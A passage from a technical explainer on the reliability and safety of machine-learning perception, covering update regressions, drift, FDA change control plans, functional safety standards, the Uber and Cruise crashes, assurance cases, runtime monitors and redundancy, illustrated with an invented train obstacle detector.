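The score at (1, 0.4) is now 0.14, which corrects the mistake. But the score at (1.5, 0.1) has also risen, from −0.1 to about 0.54, although the engineers never trained the classifier on that point. If the track there is clear, the classifier now reports an obstacle that does not exist.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An update can cause many negative flips even when it improves overall accuracy. Suppose an update raises the invented detector's accuracy from 95% to 96% on 10,000 test pictures, so that it gets 400 wrong instead of 500. At best, the update corrected 100 mistakes and introduced none. At worst, it corrected all 500, and its 400 mistakes, 4% of the test set, are all on pictures that the old version got right.

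*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that the share of cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong cannot exceed the new model's error rate. If the old model is right 95% of the time, the new model is wrong 4% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the expected share is 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%, which is close to the 4% limit.

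### How often updates break things

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips between successive versions of open language models. They always took the model's most probable next word, so random variation between runs does not explain the changes. The table shows five of their results. The last column gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, not the share of all cases.

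| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Formerly right | Now wrong | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (programming) | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
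| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |

All of these updates improved accuracy, but the share of broken answers ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. Some of the highest rates probably reflect lucky guesses that the updated model did not repeat. The old Qwen model, for example, answered only 1,245 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so larger models may have different rates.

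Image classifiers, which are closer to the invented detector, have the same problem. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied updates that add new categories to a classifier. In one experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of cases went from right to wrong. The update must therefore have corrected about 9.4% of cases.

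Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to reproduce the old one's correct answers. Ricci and colleagues combined this with a training change that keeps the old categories further from the decision boundary. In an ImageNet experiment, their method cut negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09%, leaving about two thirds of them.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can lose robustness on an input it still classifies correctly. After retraining, the invented train's engineers should therefore repeat both the robustness tests and the picture-by-picture comparison they made after converting the network.

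### Drift and rollback

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the camera lens yellows or bushes grow beside the track. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if the railway decided that trains must now stop for deer.

The most direct way to detect drift is to count failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. Suppose 500 trains together meet 500 obstacles a month, and the probability of a miss rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Expected misses then rise from 0.5 to 2.5 a month. If three misses in one month trigger an alarm, false alarms will occur about once every six years. After the change, the alarm will take a little over two months on average, during which the trains will miss five or six obstacles. Even this assumes the operator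 learns of every miss, perhaps from a second sensor.

Engineers can find changes in the pictures much sooner by comparing measurements such as average brightness with those from the original test set. They need no labels for this and have thousands of pictures to work with. However, these measurements and recall do not always change together. Low winter sun could trigger the alarm every year without causing a single miss, while a new style of work clothing could make people hard to detect but barely change the average brightness.

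If an update causes a problem, the quickest repair is usually to restore the previous version, known as a rollback. This could take minutes instead of 500 hours, provided the operator has kept the old weights, the converted network and the matching brake logic. A rollback is unlikely to help against drift, because the older version has to work in the same changed surroundings.

Rollback also breaks cases that the new version got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgments, and moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's correct judgments.

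Sheng and Lu kept both versions and sent the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk to the old one. For one update, this repaired five of 17 negative flips on a programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases it repaired more than a quarter of the flips, but accuracy stayed the same or fell by 0.3 points, because the old model got other requests wrong. They chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance might do worse.

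### Systems that keep learning in use

Continual learning, where a system keeps learning while in service, could let it adapt to drift without a long repair. The main danger is a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs influence the data it learns from.

Suppose the invented train saves its pictures every day, labels each one "obstacle" or "clear track" by the detector's own score, and retrains the network overnight. If the detector misses a walker, that picture enters the training data as "clear track", and the next version is more likely to miss similar walkers. A test that used the same labels would not reveal the problem, as with the discarded small labels.

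Human review does not necessarily break the loop. If staff check only the pictures that made the train brake, they will correct needless stops but never see the pictures in which the detector missed a person, so each round of training makes the network brake less. The operator also needs labels that do not depend on the detector, for instance from radar or people who check a random sample of the pictures it marked as clear.

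Continual learning also weakens the evidence for safety, because the tested version is no longer the one in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about medical devices that could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed. The problem grows if each device learns separately. Suppose 500 trains with identical detectors meet 30,000 obstacles without a miss. By the rule of three, this supports a miss probability of at most one in 10,000. If every train has its own version, each version has met only 60 obstacles, which supports a limit of one in 20.

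### Approving changes in advance

Planned updates pose a similar problem for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. When a device needs changing, the manufacturer generally has to make a new submission.

A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the manufacturer can specify in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. The FDA's December 2024 version explains the three parts of a plan in detail:

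- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes. It states whether software or people will make them, whether every device will get the same change, and how often updates will happen.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with pass marks set in advance. It also names the triggers for retraining, such as drift.
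- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the tests will keep the device safe and effective.

The device must keep its intended use under a plan, and the FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of changes that are specific enough to test. It will consider plans for automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. Significant changes outside the plan are likely to need a new submission.

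The manufacturer has to produce much of the original evidence again. The 2024 version calls for tests of the whole device, using data kept separate from the training data. The tests should show that the updated device meets its specifications, including any the change was not meant to affect, and compare it with both the original device and the version it replaces. Without the comparison with the original, a device allowed to lose one percentage point of performance per update could lose five points over five updates and still pass every test. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

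*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system falls back on version 1 when these data are missing.

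The new version had to meet the original targets again, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly identifies as not having it. The results also had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more in either measure compared with version 1. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The update passed, although these differences could be due to chance.

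The two versions disagreed on ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight and wrong about two, so it got wrong two of the 222 diagnoses that version 1 had got right. This is a much lower rate than in most of the language-model updates, perhaps because version 2 still contains the original network. The 10-point margin would be far too wide for the invented train, where it could allow a new detector to miss nearly one person in ten whom the old one would have found.

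Most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA is still extending the approach. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities for 2026.

Suppose the engineers of the invented train spend 200 of the 500 repair hours waiting for approval. A similar scheme, with a plan agreed in advance, would remove this wait, cutting the repair to 300 hours and raising availability from 66.7% to 76.9%. The engineers would still need those 300 hours to collect the data, retrain the network and repeat the tests.

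## Safety

A plan for approving updates in advance can return the hypothetical train to service sooner, but more running hours do not make it safer. A train that never leaves the depot is safe because it cannot hit anyone, but it is useless because its availability is zero.

A system can be reliable and still dangerous. If the requirements define a person only as an upright figure, a train's detector can meet them perfectly and still miss someone lying on the track, whom the train then runs over. Engineers measuring reliability against these requirements would record no failure, although it is a failure under the 2004 taxonomy.

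### Hazard, risk and safety integrity

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, takes its basic definitions from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems:

- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, such as a moving train.
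- A **hazardous event** is one that may result in harm, such as a train approaching a walker without braking.
- **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity.
- **Safety** is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

This definition of safety allows some risk, so it is less strict than the 2004 taxonomy's "absence of catastrophic consequences". How much risk is tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art, so a risk that a railway accepted in 1980 may be intolerable today.

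Under IEC 61508, engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They design the hazard out if they can, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings last. On the invented line, a footbridge would remove the need to cross the track, the detector and brakes are a protective device, and a sign could warn walkers to keep off. A safety function is what a protective device does against a particular hazardous event. Here the function is to stop the train before it reaches a person.

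Safety integrity is the probability that a safety function works as required under the stated conditions. IEC 61508 divides it into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and uses different measures for functions needed at most once a year and those needed more often.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
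| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a train runs 4,380 hours a year and meets one obstacle a month, or 0.0027 obstacles per hour. If its detector misses one obstacle in 10,000, the train has 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the SIL 2 range. To reach SIL 4, the detector would have to miss fewer than four in a million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 820,000 encounters without a miss. A fleet of 500 such trains would need 137 years to have that many.

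Engineers estimate numerical rates for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, but they do not normally establish the safety integrity level of software by counting failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recur whenever the same conditions do. To prevent them, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar scale from A to D.

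### Harm when nothing has broken

Safety engineering for critical systems has two traditions. Functional safety deals with harm from malfunctions, including flipped bits, broken valves and programming mistakes. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction. Its standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022), covers incomplete specifications, functions that perform too poorly in some situations, and foreseeable misuse.

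ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. On the invented line, low sun is a known hazardous situation, so the engineers can retrain the detector or restrict when the train runs. A child in a cardboard robot costume is an unknown one until someone thinks of it or encounters it. Engineers try to reduce both kinds of hazardous situation by searching for unknown ones and changing the design to cope with known ones, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones remain.

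Learned perception falls largely under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). When a network misses a pedestrian, its weights are usually intact and the hardware and code are working correctly, but the network isn't good enough to detect the pedestrian in that image.

However, the boundary is not sharp. The annotation software discarded small labels because of a fault, which the checks on development tools that functional safety requires might have found. The network could have had the same weakness without any malfunction if the engineers had never photographed anyone at 300 metres.

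### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and its driving system reported no faults in these sensors during the trip.

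The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman about 107 metres away, 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how the system then interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
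| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so its perception was unreliable, but a wrong label need not have been fatal. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. The path prediction was therefore not robust to classification errors.

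The specification also did not cover a known hazard, people crossing the road outside a crossing. The system did not assign these people the goal of crossing, and could not predict that they would cross unless it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way, and the company's training prepared operators for it.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the system could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. The design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown,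 and the car hit her at 39 mph.

In addition to the delay, the system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let the deceleration grow by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system detected the emergency. If the brakes had responded instantly within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the growth in deceleration from 5 to 20, which lowers the calculated impact speed to about 23 mph. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have allowed the car to stop in time even under the original limits, because it was then about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop.

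The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off in autonomous mode. The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the estimate is favourable.

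The human supervisor was the last safeguard. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision.

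The supervisor's distraction was a foreseeable weakness of the design. People who monitor a system that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the recordings from the operator-facing cameras. In the 2004 taxonomy's terms, the fallback was unavailable because she was not ready to provide correct service.

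Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber's engineers already knew this case, so the result shows that they had fixed this sequence of failures, but not that the car could handle others.

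### The fallback that did harm in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a timeline, which the next table draws on.

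| Seconds from impact | What happened | Property that failed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The taxi accelerated while the woman crossed its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone in time | Safety: little margin if she turned back |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her; the taxi had not considered that the two might collide | Safety: a gap in the intended function |
| −2.0 | The taxi began to lose track of her | Robustness of perception |
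| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact | Reliability of collision detection |
| 1.8 | After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, it began to pull over | Safety of the fallback |
| 5.8 | It registered abnormal wheel movement and began its final stop | None: this check limited the harm |

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, using Exponent's stopping calculations, argues that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have avoided it. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and the taxi was moving at 8.2 metres per second. A hard stop at 9 metres per second squared takes about 3.7 metres, which leaves roughly a third of a second for the system to react. Avoiding her was therefore just possible,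 but the taxi took about half a second to send its braking command.

Just before impact, the taxi's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the taxi responded as it would to a side collision and tried to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it dragged her as it drove on to find another place to stop.

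Unlike in Tempe, misclassification did not contribute to this part of the accident, because the software responded to a collision with any small object as if it were a person. Her position mattered instead. Exponent reported no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. It used "fault" more narrowly than the 2004 taxonomy, under which the error in the map would be a fault.

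The car pulled over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term is misleading, since it means only a stable, stopped state, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible, but with a person under the car it was far more dangerous than staying still. A fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis. This one depended on knowing where everyone was just after a collision, when the sensors were least able to detect them.

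Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision, but the taxi was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the taxi would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had waited for their confirmation. Waiting would have kept the taxi in the traffic lane for longer, but that is a minor drawback after a collision with a person.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after the state's vehicle department accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Investigators from Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). It later paid $500,000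 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### How current documents admit AI into safety functions

When TR 5469 appeared in January 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report contains no binding requirements but offers an example classification scheme. One axis, the usage level, describes AI's role in the system.

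| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the invented train |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make such decisions | A network that checks the camera for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the brake logic |
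| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test pictures |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network that recommends lower speeds, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A passenger counter |

The other axis is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers can show that the AI has the required properties. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to show this. For Class II, engineers can show it only by using additional methods. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A single component can contain parts in different classes. For example, the library code that multiplies the invented network's numbers could be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

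ISO/IEC combine the axes in a table. Existing risk reduction methods apply to any component that is in Class I or at Level D. Class II components at the other levels need additional requirements, which developers have to work out for each application. The table gives no route to approval for Class III components at these levels. Only AI at Level D may continue to learn in operation.

The hypothetical detector is at Level A1, so its approval depends on whether it belongs to Class II or Class III. The scheme alone doesn't determine the class, which depends on how convincing the additional methods are, so two assessors could classify the same network differently.

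Some developers avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, while an independent, conventional system handles emergency shutdown. Its designers place the AI at Level D. That classification is debatable, because operators who trust a wrong prediction may act too late and leave more leaks to the shutdown system, and TR 5469 lists a change in how often a safety system must act as an example of Level C. The invented train cannot use this arrangement while it relies on the detector to find people.

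ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it. The series was still in draft in spring 2026, and the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April.

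ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, which includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert to another document type or withdraw within six years.

Aviation authorities are introducing AI in stages, starting with the least autonomous systems. EASA's guidance covers Level 1, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where the two work as a team, but not the more autonomous Level 3. These levels describe how much the AI does, unlike integrity levels, which limit how often a system may fail. In November 2025 the agency began a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. SAE International and EUROCAE were still preparing joint guidelines in 2025.

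### Integrity levels and assurance cases

Critics object that integrity levels cannot be transferred to learned components, because software achieves its level mainly through its development process. Engineers trace the code to requirements, review it and measure how much of it their tests exercise. A neural network can pass all these checks without anyone learning much about its behaviour. For example, if a network that detects people does the same multiplications for every picture, a single test picture could bring code coverage close to 100%, but the engineers would still not know how many people the network misses.

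TR 5469 notes that developers derive learned functions more from data than from specifications, and it lists the lack of a specification and limited test coverage among the problems of verification. The link between development process and failure rate is uncertain even for ordinary software, and engineers have much less experience with neural networks.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that developers do not have to borrow a level from conventional software. They can state what they claim about the component, give the evidence and expose their assumptions to criticism. Guidance known as AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, sets out such an argument for machine learning, from the safety requirements and data to training, verification and deployment. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a related method for autonomous systems. Part of the case for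 the invented train might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in 10,000 | 30,000 staged encounters without a miss | The staged encounters resemble real ones |
| The training data cover people at every distance up to 300 metres | A count of labelled people by distance | The labels are complete |
| The train stays still after a collision until staff have checked it | Tests of the fallback with dummies | The train registers every collision |

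The second row could have exposed the missing labels before anyone trained the network, because the count would have shown almost nobody beyond 120 metres. Similarly, a safety case for Uber's tests would have had to claim that the operator would watch the road. Uber already had evidence against that claim. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the recordings only occasionally.

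An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The developers of a train detector have the same incentive to look for evidence that their system is safe.

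An assurance case does not remove the limits of statistical testing. The 30,000 encounters in the table support the same miss rate whether the engineers present them in an argument or use them to claim an integrity level. But the argument lets a reviewer see what that rate depends on, provided the reviewer understands neural networks and is independent of the people who want the train in service.

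## Combining the properties in one system

The hypothetical train's network will sometimes fail to detect a person, however well engineers train and test it. The rest of the system has to prevent that mistake from causing a collision. Designers mainly do this with a simple controller that can take over from the learned one, a runtime monitor and a fallback, or redundant channels that work in different ways.

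### A simple controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers safely, has three parts. A learned controller normally runs the machine because it performs better. A simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers can analyse, is always ready to take over. A monitor switches control between them. Engineers don't need to prove anything about the learned controller, but they must show that the monitor will switch while the simple controller can still recover.

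*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes two such systems. One balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The researchers calculated a set of angles and speeds from which the simple controller can bring the pendulum back upright. They defined an index that is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of this set. A small neural network has control until the index reaches 1. The simple controller then takes over until the index falls below 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

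A single bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was short and their calculated set was smaller than the true one. They never saw the problem in their experiments, but they advise designers to allow for it.

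Their other system is a small rover that drives along a corridor. A neural network steers it, while a separate program controls its speed using lidar distances. As an obstacle gets closer, the program limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still finished the course, because the program slowed it near the walls.

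The attack was mild and changed only the part of the system that the design treats as untrustworthy. The network and the safety program share one chip, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart by dividing the computer into isolated virtual machines. This protects the motors from a compromised network, but a chip failure would disable both the network and the safety program.

The design suits the rover because lidar measures the distance to a wall directly. The invented train, however, has to recognise a person 300 metres away, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A simple controller can therefore protect the train only within the range at which a simple sensor can detect people. If a radar with conventional software reliably finds people within 100 metres,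 the highest speed from which the train can stop in that distance is √(2 × 1 × 100), or 14.1 metres per second, which is 51 km/h. If the simple controller enforced this limit, the network's mistakes would hardly matter for safety, but the train could not reach 80 km/h.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that, in Simplex designs generally, the learned controller has only as much freedom as the region engineers can certify for the safe controller allows. They enlarge this region by switching between several safe controllers as the context changes.

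### What runtime monitors observe

A runtime monitor can check the surroundings, the input, the inside of the network or its output. The table gives an example of each for the invented train.

| What the monitor checks | Reason for an alarm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | A sensor reports visibility below 400 metres | A frosted lens in clear weather |
| The picture | It is far darker than the training pictures | A person in unusual clothing in an otherwise ordinary picture |
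| The network's internal values or confidence | The score is 0.45, just below the braking threshold | A person who leaves no trace in the network |
| The output over time | A walker 250 metres ahead vanishes between two pictures | A walker whom the network never detected |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* reports tests of three monitors on a network that finds runways. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits for a normal approach. The second rejected any picture whose brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) was extreme compared with the training pictures. The third checked the network's internal values for any unlike those seen during correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures, partly because the researchers required it to locate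 the runway precisely. The percentages in the next table are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | All pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Picture | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

The position and picture monitors did hardly better than rejecting pictures at random, which would reject wrong and correct answers at the same rate. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the pictures, yet the error rate among those they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject pictures from outside the operational design domain even when the network gets them right. Still, the researchers conclude that availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical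 use.

The results on deliberately corrupted pictures depended on the corruption. The network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures with the strongest noise, and the picture monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. The network was wrong on 38.6% of pictures with a medium frosted blur, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a much better result for a monitor that tracks objects over time, which detected 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. In one failure, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output without leaving the area under observation, which is physically impossible. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 79% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario. The rates are also calculated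 per scenario instead of per picture, so they aren't comparable with those for the runway monitors.

A similar rule would be easy to write for the invented train. The train should brake if a walker vanishes from the middle of the track between one picture and the next. The pictures are a tenth of a second apart, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 15 centimetres in that time, too little to reach safety. But the rule would not have helped with the missing labels, because that network never detected the distant walker. Confidence monitors have the same weakness, so *TRIM* (2026) instead uses statistics of a lidar detector's internal values over time.

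Detecting a failure is useful only if the response improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) examines this for models that control robots, using 15 combinations of a monitor and a test setting. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing. But acting on their alarms did not produce better outcomes than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations, and it did better than acting on the same number of random alarms in only five. Changing the response to an alarm sometimes improved the outcome, so the response needs as much testing as the monitor.

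Thales lists several possible responses: an alert, a switch to a backup, reduced operation or a complete stop. Braking is usually a good response for a train, and even a late alarm can help. If the monitor triggers the brakes only 200 metres from the walker, the hypothetical train cannot stop in time, but it reaches the walker at 35 km/h instead of 80. Reduced operation, such as the 50 km/h limit during a repair, is better for lasting problems.

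### Two channels in fog

Redundancy means giving the same job to more than one channel. Suppose, with a new set of invented figures, that an obstacle appears once per 1,000 hours and the camera's network misses 1 in 100:

> 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ missed obstacles per hour

The designers add a radar that misses 2 in 100, and either channel can apply the brakes. If the radar's misses have nothing to do with the camera's, the train misses an obstacle only when both fail:

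> 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

But suppose fog affects both, so that the radar misses 30% of the obstacles that the camera has missed:

> 10⁻⁵ × 0.30 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 15 times worse, enough to drop from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 1 range in IEC 61508. The radar alone still misses only 2% of obstacles, so a test of each channel by itself would not reveal the problem.

The 30% can arise without any direct link between the channels. Suppose 3% of obstacles appear in fog, where the camera misses 25% and the radar 40%. In clear air, the camera misses about 0.26% and the radar about 0.82%. These figures give the same overall miss rates of 1% and 2%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same 10% of obstacles in fog. That is 0.3% of all obstacles, or 30% of the camera's misses.

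A monitor that stopped the train in all fog would reduce the combined rate to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If it recognised fog only nine times in ten, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still a tenth of the rate without the monitor. Adding a monitor for the one condition in which both channels fail can therefore reduce the rate more than adding a third channel that fails in the same fog.

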